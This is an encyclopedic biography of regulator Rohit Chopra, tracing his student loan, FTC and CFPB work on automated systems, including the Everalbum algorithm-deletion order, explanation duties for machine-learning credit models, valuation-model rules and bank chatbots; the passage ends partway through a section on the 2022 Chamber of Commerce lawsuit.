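# Rohit Chopra: a regulator's career and its treatment of AI and automated systems

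## Education, consulting and the student loan ombudsman post, to 2017

Rohit Chopra is an American consumer protection official and the first Secretary of California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, a new cabinet agency that oversees the state's financial and professional licensing regulators, among others. *Governor Newsom swears in Rohit Chopra as Secretary* (California Governor's Office, 2026) announced the start of his term on July 1, 2026. He was previously a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2018 to 2021 and director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from 2021 to 2025. He made his name earlier, as the CFPB's first student loan ombudsman, the official who handles complaints about private student loans. Several of those complaints were about software that moved people's money according to rules they had never been shown.

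Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, and gave it consumer protection duties that many federal agencies had shared. The bureau writes rules for mortgages, credit cards, student loans and payments, examines companies, sues those that break the law and takes complaints from the public. The FTC is much older and covers more of the economy, though not banks. Its five commissioners enforce competition law and act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

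"Unfair" and "deceptive" have technical meanings here. A practice is unfair, even if nobody lied, when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. The CFPB can also act against "abusive" practices, such as taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who does not understand a product's risks. The same tests apply whether a clerk or a computer carried out the practice.

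Disparate impact is a theory in discrimination law under which a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a lender that refuses mortgages below a certain size might turn away far more Black applicants than white ones without asking about race. The lender would then have to justify the cut-off.

### Early career

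Chopra was born in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 1982. He was president of the student body at Harvard, where he received a bachelor's degree in government in 2004. He went to South Korea on a Fulbright fellowship and received an MBA from the Wharton School in 2009. He also worked for the consultancy McKinsey & Company. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom appoints former federal regulator Rohit Chopra* (2026), dates that job from 2008 to 2010. Ballotpedia's *Rohit Chopra* gives the same years, citing his LinkedIn page and the FTC's official biography, but the biography gives no dates and lists only the sectors he worked in (financial services, health care and consumer technology). Both accounts have him starting at McKinsey before he received his MBA, and neither explains the overlap.

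After Dodd-Frank passed, Chopra joined the Treasury Department team setting up the CFPB, which opened in July 2011. The Treasury Secretary then appointed him student loan ombudsman. He also led the bureau's student loan agenda as an assistant director.

### What an ombudsman could do

Under the U.S. Code's *Private Education Loan Ombudsman* section, the ombudsman tries to resolve borrowers' complaints informally, coordinates with a counterpart at the Education Department, analyses complaint data, and makes recommendations to the CFPB director, the Treasury and Education secretaries and committees of Congress. The ombudsman must also prepare an annual report. The section lists no power to fine a company, sue it or order it to change. Under a neighbouring section of the same Act, a large financial company that answers a customer's request for information need not hand over "an algorithm used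 to derive credit scores or other risk scores".

So the job depended on publicity and on other people's powers. Chopra read the complaints, published any pattern he found, and then pressed companies, other agencies and Congress to act. His successor, Seth Frotman, later described this process in the ombudsman's annual report, published by the CFPB (2017), and credited complaints with leading to actions that returned more than $750 million to student borrowers. That figure is the office's own estimate. Frotman also acknowledged that the bureau confirmed that a complainant was a customer of the company but did not verify the complainant's account, and that complaints cannot show how common a problem is.

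Chopra's best-known early finding came from an estimate of total student debt, not from complaints. In March 2012 he told a bankers' conference in Texas that outstanding student debt had passed $1 trillion some months earlier. He explained in *Too Big to Fail*, a CFPB blog post taken from the speech, that the bureau had estimated the size of the private loan market and added the result to the federal total. The bureau understood this to be the first major effort to measure the private market. The total was well above other recent estimates. Most of it was federal debt, which lay outside the ombudsman's core remit.

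In October 2012, *The Next Front* (Petraeus and Chopra, 2012) described the trouble that military borrowers had in using the protections Congress had given them. Holly Petraeus ran the CFPB's office for servicemembers. The Servicemembers Civil Relief Act, for example, caps the interest on loans taken out before active duty, but borrowers had trouble getting the cap because they had to apply for it and loan companies processed the applications by hand. Petraeus and Chopra passed the complaints to other agencies, and the Justice Department and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took action against one large loan servicer, which returned more than $60 million to 77,000 servicemembers. The Education Department then automated the process by matching its borrowers against records of active duty and applying the cap without an application. According to CFPB figures, this has saved more than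 100,000 military borrowers over $20 million in interest each year since 2015.

During Chopra's time at the CFPB, the bureau also sued two for-profit college chains, ITT Educational Services and Corinthian Colleges, both of which later dissolved. Richard Cordray was the bureau's director at the time, and Chopra could not have brought the suits himself as ombudsman. According to his FTC biography, Chopra led efforts that won refunds from for-profit college chains, among others, and he may well have contributed to the suits as head of the student loan agenda.

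### How servicers split the payments

A student borrower usually has several loans at different interest rates. A servicer sends the bills and processes the payments, often on behalf of the debt's owner. In October 2013 the CFPB released an ombudsman's report based on more than 3,800 complaints, comments and other submissions from private loan borrowers over twelve months. The most common complaints were about payment processing. People who paid more than the amount due, hoping to clear the loan with the highest interest rate, found that the servicer had spread the money across all their loans.

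For example, a borrower might have two $10,000 loans, one at 4 percent and one at 10 percent, and pay an extra $1,000. Putting it all toward the 10 percent loan saves about $100 of interest a year. Splitting it evenly saves about $70, with $50 from the 10 percent loan and $20 from the other. The even split costs the borrower about $30 a year for as long as both loans run, and more with each further extra payment.

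Borrowers who paid too little had a related problem. Many servicers told them to send whatever they could afford, then divided it evenly among their loans, which left every loan short. Suppose someone owes $100 on each of three loans and sends $200. Only one loan is late if the servicer pays the other two in full, but all three are late if it divides the money evenly, and each can carry its own late fee.

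Chopra wrote to private loan servicers in November 2013 to ask how their systems worked. Six gave answers he could tabulate, and he reported the results without company names in a letter published by the CFPB (2014). When a borrower gave no instructions, three of the six applied extra money to the loan with the highest interest rate, and three divided it proportionally across the loans. Four honoured standing instructions from borrowers, one did so in some circumstances, and one did not. Five could not follow instructions sent through a bank's online bill-pay service, because these services often combine many customers' payments into one electronic batch, and a customer's note may not be passed on with the payment. Some servicers said their platforms could not change the rule for a single borrower, so staff had to move the money by hand afterwards. In some cases, staff did this only if the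 borrower contacted the servicer after every payment.

Chopra wrote that servicers applied extra payments according to "the logic programmed into their IT platforms", typically to fees first, then interest, then principal, with a set formula for whatever was left. None of this was AI, because the programs followed fixed rules chosen by a person and did not learn from data or predict anything about the borrower.

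Chopra suggested that servicers might choose a rule that costs customers money because of how they are paid. They generally receive a flat monthly fee per account, so they earn less when a loan ends early, and an obstacle to early repayment can raise their revenue. He did not accuse any company of designing its system to do this. In his letter, he also pointed out that federal law bans prepayment penalties on private student loans, and suggested that a servicer with no simple way to direct a payment might find it easier to comply if extra money went to the highest-rate loan by default. Consumer Finance Monitor (2014), a legal blog that takes the industry's side, called this "a thinly veiled warning". It also noted that Chopra had compared loans only on interest, and had not discussed whether other features, such as the payment options open to a borrower in default, should affect which loan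 to pay down first.

The companies' main defence was disclosure. The Huffington Post reported that John Remondi, chief executive of Sallie Mae, the largest private student lender, told investors that customers were not having the problems the bureau implied and that he considered the process "well-disclosed and fair". A trade association told the bureau that its template letter for borrowers was "unhelpful", according to American Banker, and suggested that borrowers would need to write in with each extra payment. Chopra replied that Congress had already dealt with the same problem in credit cards, where a 2009 law makes companies put payments above the minimum towards the most expensive debt.

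Half of the companies described the practice themselves, so it existed, but six voluntary answers cannot show how common it was across the market. Disclosure is a weak defence when the system that applies the rule cannot receive the customer's instructions.

### Auto-defaults

The second complaint concerned co-signers. More than 90 percent of new private student loans had one, usually a parent or grandparent, who promised to pay if the student did not. Many contracts let the lender demand the whole balance at once if the co-signer died or went bankrupt. In April 2014 the CFPB published Chopra's finding that some lenders were using this clause against borrowers who had paid on time, and then typically reporting the default to credit bureaus. The CFPB called these "auto-defaults" and thought they might arise when companies matched scans of probate and other court records against their customer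 databases without checking whether the borrower was in good standing. If so, this was another fixed rule, which put a loan into default when names on two lists matched.

The bureau wrote only that this "may be" the cause, and its caution was justified. The Huffington Post interviewed seven Sallie Mae borrowers whose families had received such demands. Four of the families had mailed the company a death certificate themselves, so their cases need not have involved a court scan. One widow sent the certificate and asked the company to take her late husband's name off their two daughters' loans, on which neither daughter had ever missed a payment. Six days later a debt collector demanded $18,662.60 from the widow. A complaint to the CFPB produced only a letter confirming that the collector would continue. Sallie Mae withdrew the demand after a member of Congress intervened.

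Consumer Finance Monitor (2014), a blog by lenders' lawyers, argued that the clause was ordinary in any co-signed loan, since the lender had set the terms on the strength of the co-signer's credit, and that bank examiners would probably object if a lender left it out. The blog also pointed out that the bureau admitted not knowing how often companies used gentler alternatives, and so could not know how often they declared defaults. Richard Hunt of the Consumer Bankers Association agreed that defaulting a reliable borrower made no business sense, but complained that Chopra had blamed a whole industry for "the bad practices of one company", meaning Sallie Mae. Navient, which had just split off from Sallie Mae with its servicing business, said it had changed its policy that spring to spare borrowers with twelve months of on-time payments. Chopra allowed that the practice might have "a legitimate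 business use".

The objection about numbers was sound, and the bureau never published a count. Yet the practice largely stopped. The biggest lenders told the bureau that they had ended auto-defaults on loans they still held, but complaints continued about loans they had sold to investors, whose servicers kept enforcing the contract. By early 2016, after Chopra had left, CFPB examiners had found that at least one servicer acted unfairly when it used an ambiguous clause to declare defaults after a co-signer's bankruptcy, because a reasonable borrower would not read the clause that way. In October 2016 the Consumer Bankers Association reported that its members had removed the basis for such defaults from new contracts. Frotman recorded all this in the CFPB's 2017 report. The change took two and a half years and needed no new rule, only the application of the unfairness test to an automatic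 process and lenders' own view that the practice lost them money.

### The Education Department and the Consumer Federation of America

Chopra left the CFPB in 2015. His testimony that October, the Center for American Progress' *Consumer Protection and Higher Education Financing Alternatives* (2015), compared private student lending with subprime mortgages, where regulators had been slow to act despite years of warnings. In 2016 he became a special adviser to the Secretary of Education, working on loan servicing, avoidable defaults and enforcement. The department hired the companies that serviced federal student loans and oversaw them as a client. As ombudsman, Chopra had told reporters that this arrangement left a gap in oversight, and that servicers might be using the same systems for federal and private loans.

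He then joined the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, as a senior fellow. In 2017 he published a report there showing that more than a million Americans had defaulted on a student loan in 2016. Nearly all federal borrowers had a legal right to payments based on their income, and for some the payment would have been zero. But they had to apply, and renew each year, through the same servicers. That autumn, Frotman's office was still receiving complaints about lost paperwork and wrongful rejections.

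## Commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, 2018 to 2021

By law, no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to the same party. A president therefore has to fill some seats from outside his own party, and by custom takes recommendations from the other party's Senate leader. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, recommended Chopra for an open Democratic seat in 2017, and President Trump nominated him. The Senate confirmed him unanimously in April 2018, and he took office on May 2.

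Republicans held the majority until early 2021, under chairman Joseph Simons. A commissioner in the minority can vote, ask the staff for briefings and publish statements, but only the commission as a body can demand documents, file a lawsuit or refer a case to the Justice Department. Chopra used his statements much as he had used the ombudsman's reports, to press people who had the power to act. Brody and Larson (2019), in *FTC Democrat Tells States*, reported, for example, that he told state attorneys general, 45 of whom were investigating Facebook, that "the ball really is in your court".

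### Facebook and the price of breaking an order

Chopra thought that companies break the law when it pays, so a fine smaller than the profit from a violation would not deter them. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) on the Facebook settlement, he wrote, "Breaking the law has to be riskier than following it." When a company had already broken an FTC order, he wanted the agency to fine it, limit the business practice itself, require changes to the company's governance, and investigate its executives.

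Since 2012, an FTC order had barred Facebook from misleading users about privacy. The commission opened an investigation in March 2018, after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on millions of users through a personality quiz. Investigators found that outside apps could still collect data that users had restricted to their friends. Facebook had also let apps that spent enough on advertising collect more data than its policies allowed, and had targeted ads using phone numbers that people gave for security. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and set up a privacy committee on its board, in a deal the commission approved 3-2.

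Chopra objected first that the order let Facebook decide how much data to collect, as long as it documented the risks. He compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seat belts instead of installing them. He also objected that the majority had cited no estimate of what Facebook gained from its violations. In 2012, the agency had obtained $22.5 million from Google for breaking an FTC order, more than five times Google's estimated gains of $4 million. Chopra believed that Facebook's gains alone were well above $5 billion, though he gave no figure of his own.

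The settlement also released Facebook and its officers and directors from liability for any violation of the 2012 order before that point, including violations the FTC did not know about. Chopra could find no earlier FTC order with so broad a release. He wrote that the majority cited no sworn testimony from Mark Zuckerberg or any other executive to justify it, while the FTC routinely questioned and charged the heads of small firms. The FTC had also charged Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive in the same affair.

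Christine Wilson, one of the three Republicans, defended the deal in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019), saying it gave users "meaningful and immediate protections" and would deter other companies. The majority also argued that nobody could be sure what a court would award. Chopra accepted this but said the FTC should have opened with a stronger demand and finished its investigation first. He added that it could have rewritten the 2012 order through an internal procedure, without asking a court for new restrictions.

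The majority's caution looks better in hindsight on one point. Chopra had relied partly on a section of the FTC Act that the agency used at the time to recover companies' gains. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this section does not let the FTC seek money. The ruling did not affect civil penalties for breaking an order or his complaint about the executives.

### YouTube and an algorithm trained on children's data

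The second dissent, in September 2019, was from a settlement with Google over YouTube, which Google owns. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids companies to collect personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and allows fines for a first violation. The FTC and New York's attorney general alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of channels it knew were for children to target advertising at them. Google agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York.

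Chopra's dissent, again titled *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), argued that Google would still make a profit. His estimate extended revenue from targeted advertising over the whole period of the violation and allowed for growth. The published version blacks out the figures, so outsiders cannot check the calculation. He also listed benefits that the estimate left out. YouTube's recommendation engine, a neural network, learns from viewing histories which video will keep someone watching. Children's histories had made it better at holding children's attention, and a rival that obeyed the law could not have caught up in the same way. The settlement did nothing about the added value of "its predictive algorithm trained by ill-gotten data". The idea that an order should address this value was behind the Everalbum order sixteen months later.

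Simons and Wilson answered him in their *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson* (2019), pointing out that the payment was almost 30 times the largest previous penalty under the children's privacy law. They agreed that a penalty should exceed the gains and said this one did. In court, the FTC would have had to prove, channel by channel, that Google actually knew the content was for children, and only the income from those channels would count. The order also required YouTube to build a system for creators to label children's videos, a burden no competitor faced. They wrote that they chose "not to gamble the protection of children now" in the hope of a jackpot later. Chopra called this a false choice because the FTC had never opened with a demand above Google's gains.

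Simons and Wilson had the better legal argument about the algorithm. The children's privacy law specifically allows a company to run analytics on children's content, so it was far from clear that the violation had produced the improvement in the recommendation engine. They called that theory "highly speculative". To take an algorithm away, the FTC would need a case with a much more direct link between the misconduct and the model.

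### Discrimination, bots and tenant screening

In May 2020 the FTC charged a car dealer with racial discrimination for the first time. It alleged that the general manager of Bronx Honda had told staff to charge Black and Hispanic customers higher interest rates than white ones. According to the law firm Orrick (2020), the defendants agreed to pay $1.5 million in redress without admitting the allegations, and could arrange credit only if they set up a fair lending program that capped the dealer's markup on loans. All five commissioners voted for the case.

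Chopra used the case to argue about algorithms, although no algorithm had set the dealer's prices. In his *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020), he observed that regulators rarely find direct evidence of racist intent, as they had here. The FTC's analysis of the dealer's loan data had also found a disparate impact, which can be shown without evidence of intent. This kind of analysis matters more with machine learning, because a model that never receives a person's race can find a proxy for it in other data, such as postcodes in a segregated city.

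Fair lending law covers only credit, and other statutes cover housing and jobs. Chopra proposed using the FTC's general ban on unfair practices against discrimination that these laws don't cover. His example was a ride-hailing app whose pricing algorithm charges women more than men for similar trips at night. No lender, landlord or employer is involved, but the higher price could still meet the test for unfairness, and the FTC would not have to prove intent.

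Critics object that Congress wrote the unfairness test without mentioning discrimination. Noah Phillips, a Republican commissioner who had voted for the Bronx Honda case, made a related complaint in a later case, writing in his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* that the commission had included a count solely "to announce to the world" that it had expanded its own authority. Chopra later took the theory that discrimination can be an unfair practice to the CFPB.

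His statement on social media bots, automated accounts that pose as people, also came in 2020 but relied less on existing law. The FTC had told a Senate committee that its ban on deception could cover some bot activity, depending on the facts of each case. It had used the ban against Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and likes. Chopra thought the larger problem was that platforms could not be trusted to police bots themselves. Montgomery McCracken's *FTC Signals Intent to Focus on Use of Social Media Bots* quoted his reason, that the platforms' "core incentives do not align" with removing them. MediaPost's *FTC's Chopra Says Congress May Need To Revisit Tech Companies' 'Privileges'* reported his suggestion that Congress might have to reconsider the platforms' legal protections. He had made a similar argument about Facebook's business model.

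For tenant screening, Chopra could rely on an older and more exact law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires reasonable steps to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". Screening companies assemble reports on people who apply to rent a home, often by matching names against criminal records. In his *Introductory Remarks of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020) to the National Fair Housing Alliance that October, he said that loose matching fills these reports with errors, which can have discriminatory effects. He argued that a screening company might have a business reason for using criminal records, but not for using the wrong person's. This approach avoids the dispute over unfairness because a regulator can act against errors without proving discrimination.

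### Everalbum

About 12 million people installed Ever, a photo storage app. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, its owner, Everalbum, added a feature in February 2017 that used face recognition to group pictures by the people in them. At first the feature was on for everyone, and nobody could turn it off. In May 2018 the company began asking users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union for permission first. Other users did not get this choice until April 2019, although a help page had implied since July 2018 that the feature ran only with a user's consent. About a quarter of the 300,000 users who answered said no.

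Everalbum was also building face recognition to sell. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four training sets. It discarded the technology built from the first two sets and sent the technology from the third to a federal laboratory for accuracy testing. It used the technology from the fourth in Paravision, its product for business customers, who used it for security and access control. The user photos in the fourth set came only from people who had agreed to face recognition, but the prompt they saw asked about albums of their friends and didn't mention a commercial product. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. About 36,000 people did so, but until October 2019 the company didn't delete any of their photos.

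All five commissioners supported the settlement with Everalbum that the FTC announced in January 2021. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days from the final order to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, and 90 days to delete "face embeddings" made without express consent. An embedding is a string of numbers that software computes from a face to compare it with other faces. The company also had 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with face data from Ever's users. It had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

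The last requirement was algorithm deletion. Training a face recognition model on photos sets the numbers inside it, and deleting the photos afterwards does not change those numbers. An order covering only the photos would therefore have let Everalbum keep the model it had trained on them. Engineers generally have no reliable way to remove the effect of particular photos from a trained model, so the order required Everalbum to delete the whole model. The company could still train another on faces it had obtained properly.

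In his *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this "an important course correction" after the Facebook and YouTube settlements, which had let both companies keep such technology. A fine works only if it exceeds the company's gain, which is hard to measure, as the YouTube argument had shown. Deletion removes the gain without requiring the regulator to measure it. Chopra did not consider deletion a substitute for a fine, however, and called the lack of a penalty "unfortunate". The FTC could not impose one because the law allows no civil penalty for a first deceptive practice, as the agency explained in *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc* (2021), a letter to the World Privacy Forum.

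Chopra's criticism of face recognition went further than the case required. He called the technology "fundamentally flawed", said that it reinforced harmful biases, and supported moratoria on its use, but the complaint contained no evidence of bias in Everalbum's software. The complaint did support his argument that Congress should not override state privacy laws, because the company had asked for permission beforehand in the three states with biometric data laws.

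Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the FTC, called the deletion order a "significant precedent", according to JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc*. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt, had also covered algorithms, although the law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *Everalbum Settles FTC Claims Alleging Deceptive Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) that it knew of no earlier FTC settlement like Everalbum's. The firm also noted that the complaint described how Everalbum trained its models but did not charge the training as a violation. Both counts concerned false statements to users, so the harshest part of the order dealt with conduct the FTC had not charged. Because Everalbum settled, no court had to decide whether the FTC could have won that remedy.

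The order probably did Everalbum little harm. The company had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and released a new model that September. A representative told Biometric Update, for *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*, that the new model used no data from Ever's users and that the order "mirrors the course we had already set". Deletion could not take back the company's earnings from the old model, or the customers and engineering experience it had gained while the model was in use. A business that still depended on a single model would suffer far more, and Perkins Coie warned that such an order could threaten some companies' existence. Enforcement also relies heavily on the company's sworn statements, though the FTC promised to publish Everalbum's compliance report with trade secrets removed.

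### Rules instead of cases

The lack of a fine in Everalbum led Chopra to turn to the FTC's power to write rules. The agency had settled scores of cases about deceptive data practices, and nobody seriously disputed that the practices were illegal, but it had never codified those cases in a formal rule. A company that breaks a consumer protection rule can face penalties for a first violation. In October 2020, Chopra and Samuel Levine published a paper on another neglected power, which lets the FTC seek penalties from a company that knowingly engages in conduct the commission has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else.

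He made a broader argument about competition law with Lina Khan, his former legal adviser, who became FTC chair in 2021. Their paper, *The Case for "Unfair Methods of Competition" Rulemaking* (2020), proposed that the FTC define some unfair methods of competition by rule. American antitrust law develops almost entirely through lawsuits, and courts judge most conduct by weighing its effects in the particular market. This takes years and costly expert testimony, and the result may offer little guidance for the next case, so businesses cannot tell in advance what is legal. A rule gives them notice, and people who could never afford to join a lawsuit can comment on a draft.

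The main objection is that Congress never gave the FTC this rulemaking power. Chopra and Khan relied on a short clause in the FTC Act of 1914 that lets the agency make rules to carry out the Act. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted that reading in 1973. Opponents respond that the clause appears in a list of investigative powers and concerns only the agency's own procedures, and that Congress would not have hidden authority over the whole economy there.

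Under Khan, the FTC tested the theory with a 2024 rule banning most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from moving to a rival employer. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule nationwide that August, ruling that the FTC has no power to make substantive competition rules. In September 2025, under Republican leadership, the agency dropped its appeal. The 1973 decision still stands, but the Texas ruling ended the only major attempt to base a competition rule on it since Chopra and Khan published their argument.

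## Director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2021 to 2025

The Senate confirmed Chopra as director of the CFPB on September 30, 2021, by 50 votes to 48. No Republican supported him, according to The Hill's *Senate confirms Chopra to lead Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, and Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the banking committee, predicted a return to the "rogue, unaccountable, anti-business agency" of the Obama years. Unlike the FTC, the CFPB has a single director, so Chopra no longer had to win a vote to open an investigation or propose a rule. Most of his agenda had little to do with AI. The bureau wrote rules to cut credit card late fees and overdraft charges, set up a public register of repeat offenders, and required banks to share a customer's data with another company at the customer's request (open banking). In October 2021 it ordered six technology companies,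 including Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, to explain how their payment services used customers' data. Over his term it obtained nearly $10 billion in refunds and penalties.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Chopra's best-known work on AI at the bureau concerned lenders' duty to explain why they deny credit. Congress created this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. A lender who turns someone down must give specific reasons, in what is called an adverse action notice. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Congress expected the requirement to discourage discrimination and to help applicants who knew the reason improve their finances or correct a mistake.

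Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to give the principal reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, even if they seem odd. If an old car counted against the applicant, the notice has to list "age of automobile", but the lender doesn't have to explain why it matters.

Identifying the main reasons for a refusal is easy with an old-fashioned scorecard, which adds up points for income, past repayments and so on. The lender lists the items on which the applicant lost the most points. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of inputs, and the effect of each can depend on the others. A missed phone bill might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone with a long one, so there is no table of points to consult. Lenders therefore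 often run a second program that estimates how much each input contributed, for example by changing one input and recalculating the score. These estimates are approximate, and two such programs can give different main reasons for the same refusal.

The bureau took up this problem in May 2022 in a circular, a document that tells federal and state enforcers how the bureau reads existing law. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that the duty applies to every credit decision, "regardless of the technology used". A lender could not defend itself by arguing that its model was too complicated to understand. If it relied on an approximate explanation, it had to be able to check that the explanation was accurate, and the bureau warned that this might be impossible for some models. A lender therefore could not use a model if it had no way to get accurate reasons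 out of it. Chopra told lenders, in remarks quoted by Financial Services Perspectives, that they were "not absolved of their legal responsibilities" if they left the decision to such a model.

The legal reasoning is hard to fault. The Act has no exception for complicated methods, and an exception would reward lenders for knowing less about their own decisions. But the bureau did not say how accurate an approximation had to be or how to test one, so a lender's engineers would have to answer those questions.

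The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* followed in September 2023 and dealt with the wording of the notice. The bureau provides a sample form with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. A lender that ticks the closest reason on the list breaks the law if that reason is not the real one. An accurate reason can also be too vague. If a model turned down an applicant because of their profession, the bureau thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

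Suppose a woman applies for a credit card and lets the lender analyse a year of payments from her bank account. The model rejects her application, mainly because she made several payments to pawnshops. The lender cannot tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", because her income was not the reason. "Purchasing history" is true but gives her almost no information. The lender would probably have to name the pawnshop payments as the reason. She might then discover that her bank had wrongly categorised a jeweller as a pawnshop, and ask the lender to reconsider.

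The CFPB's own example about spending involved a lender cutting an existing customer's credit limit, but the same duty covers new applications. The example resembled a 2008 case in which the FTC alleged that the card company CompuCredit cut the limits of customers who used pawnshops and nightclubs. The bureau added that a lender who discloses its reason honestly may still break the law if the factor discriminates against a protected group.

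In January 2025, in the last weeks of Chopra's term, the bureau reported on its examinations of lenders' credit scoring models, some of which used more than a thousand variables. Some lenders had not properly checked their methods for producing the reasons they gave for refusing credit. Examiners also found differences in outcomes between groups of applicants, and told lenders to look for alternative models that would reduce those differences while serving the same business purpose. The report named no companies and gave no rates, so outsiders could not tell how common these failings were.

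The bureau also tried to regulate the data that companies feed into such decisions. In December 2024 it proposed a rule that would treat data brokers as consumer reporting companies if they sell information such as income or credit scores. These brokers would then fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Chopra had invoked at the FTC against tenant screening companies, and could sell reports only for purposes the act allows. The bureau had not finalized the rule when he left.

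### Automated home valuations

An automated valuation model estimates the price of a home from data about the property and sales of similar homes. A low estimate can prevent a buyer from purchasing a home by reducing how much they can borrow. Suppose a lender will lend up to 80 percent of a home's value, and the buyer has agreed to pay $300,000. If the model estimates the value at $300,000, the buyer can borrow $240,000. If the estimate is $270,000, the limit falls to $216,000 and the buyer has to find another $24,000. A model trained on past prices can also repeat the undervaluation of homes in Black neighbourhoods. In a statement published by the CFPB, Chopra described discriminatory valuations as equally harmful "whether computed by an algorithm or conducted in-person".

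Congress had ordered regulators to set quality standards for these models in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but they did not finish the job until 2024. The CFPB and five other agencies issued the rule together, and the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) set October 1, 2025, as the date it would take effect. Mortgage lenders, and companies that package mortgages for investors, must have policies and controls designed to:

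- make the estimates highly reliable;
- stop anyone from manipulating the data;
- keep conflicts of interest to a minimum;
- have random samples of valuations tested and reviewed; and
- comply with discrimination law.

Congress had listed the first four itself. The agencies added discrimination under a clause that let them choose further factors.

The rule covers decisions about whether to grant or change a mortgage on a person's main home, and some decisions about packaging mortgages for sale. According to the CFPB's *Fast Facts* (2024), it does not cover routine monitoring of existing loans or a licensed appraiser's use of a model. A lender remains responsible even if another company makes the credit decision for it.

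About 50 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, and most supported its flexible approach. Some argued that the rule should apply to the companies that build the models, because lenders do not control how the models work. The agencies replied that Congress had put the duty on lenders, who could get help from their suppliers, as they do with other regulations. Other commenters were unsure how to meet the discrimination standard, and the agencies replied that discrimination law already applied to valuations and that guidance existed. The agencies set no maximum error and required no particular test, so two lenders could check the same model in quite different ways and both comply. Unlike a circular, however, the rule was binding on companies.

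### Chatbots

Federal law gives bank customers no general right to speak to a person, so Chopra had less legal authority to act when banks began to replace staff with chatbots. In June 2023 the CFPB published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, which drew on complaints from the public, bank announcements, news reports, academic papers and market research. It reported that more than 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, a figure from the research company Insider Intelligence. The bureau described this as 37 percent of the US population, but it is closer to 30 percent of the population and about 37 percent of adults. All ten of the largest commercial banks had a chatbot. Many of the industry's chatbots still relied on fixed menus or keywords, but some banks had started to use large language models, which compose an answer by predicting the text that comes next.

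The bureau accepted that chatbots can handle simple requests, such as checking a balance. Disputes are harder because a bank has legal duties when a customer reports an error, and software that reacts only to certain words may not recognise the report. Other customers ended up in what the bureau called "doom loops". One person with a credit card payment due that day got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. Another denied owing money that a debt collector had demanded, but the chat kept directing them to log in to an account they did not have. The bureau also warned that language models give wrong answers that some users cannot detect, although its evidence came from tests of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, not the banks' own.

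None of this shows how often chatbots fail. The bureau quoted eight complaints and gave no total, and people whose questions a chatbot had answered had little reason to write in. In one of the eight, it is unclear whether the chat "agents" who failed to open a dispute were software or people. The banks' records, such as the share of chats that ended with the customer asking for a person, would be much better evidence. The bureau could have demanded such records but published none. It had also announced in April, two months before the study came out, that it was "already seeing chatbots interfere" with customers' access to their banks, according to the CFPB release.

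### Discrimination as an "unfair" practice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit, but not checking accounts, money transfers or the software that decides who may open an account. At the FTC, Chopra had argued that the ban on unfair practices could fill gaps like this. On March 16, 2022, the CFPB adopted the same theory in its examination manual, the instructions its staff follow when they inspect a company. Chopra called it "unambiguously unfair" to refuse someone a bank account because of race or religion. The bureau reasoned that discrimination can meet the legal test for unfairness whether or not the company intended it.

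Judge J. Campbell Barker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas described the new instructions to examiners in *Opinion and Order* (2023). Examiners were to check whether a company tested all its decision-making processes for discrimination before using them and kept monitoring them afterwards. They were also to obtain the company's algorithms and data on its customers' demographics, and to look at its contractors. The day after the update, the law firm Troutman Pepper called it an "enormous change" in *CFPB Massively Expands Enforcement of Anti-Discrimination Through UDAAP* (2022).

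The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Bankers Association and five other business groups sued in September 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, they argued that Congress had never given the bureau this power, that the new reading contradicted the history of the word "unfair", that the bureau should have invited public comment, and that its funding was unconstitutional because it did not come from annual appropriations by Congress. Fourteen states supported the business groups, while consumer and community organisations supported the bureau.

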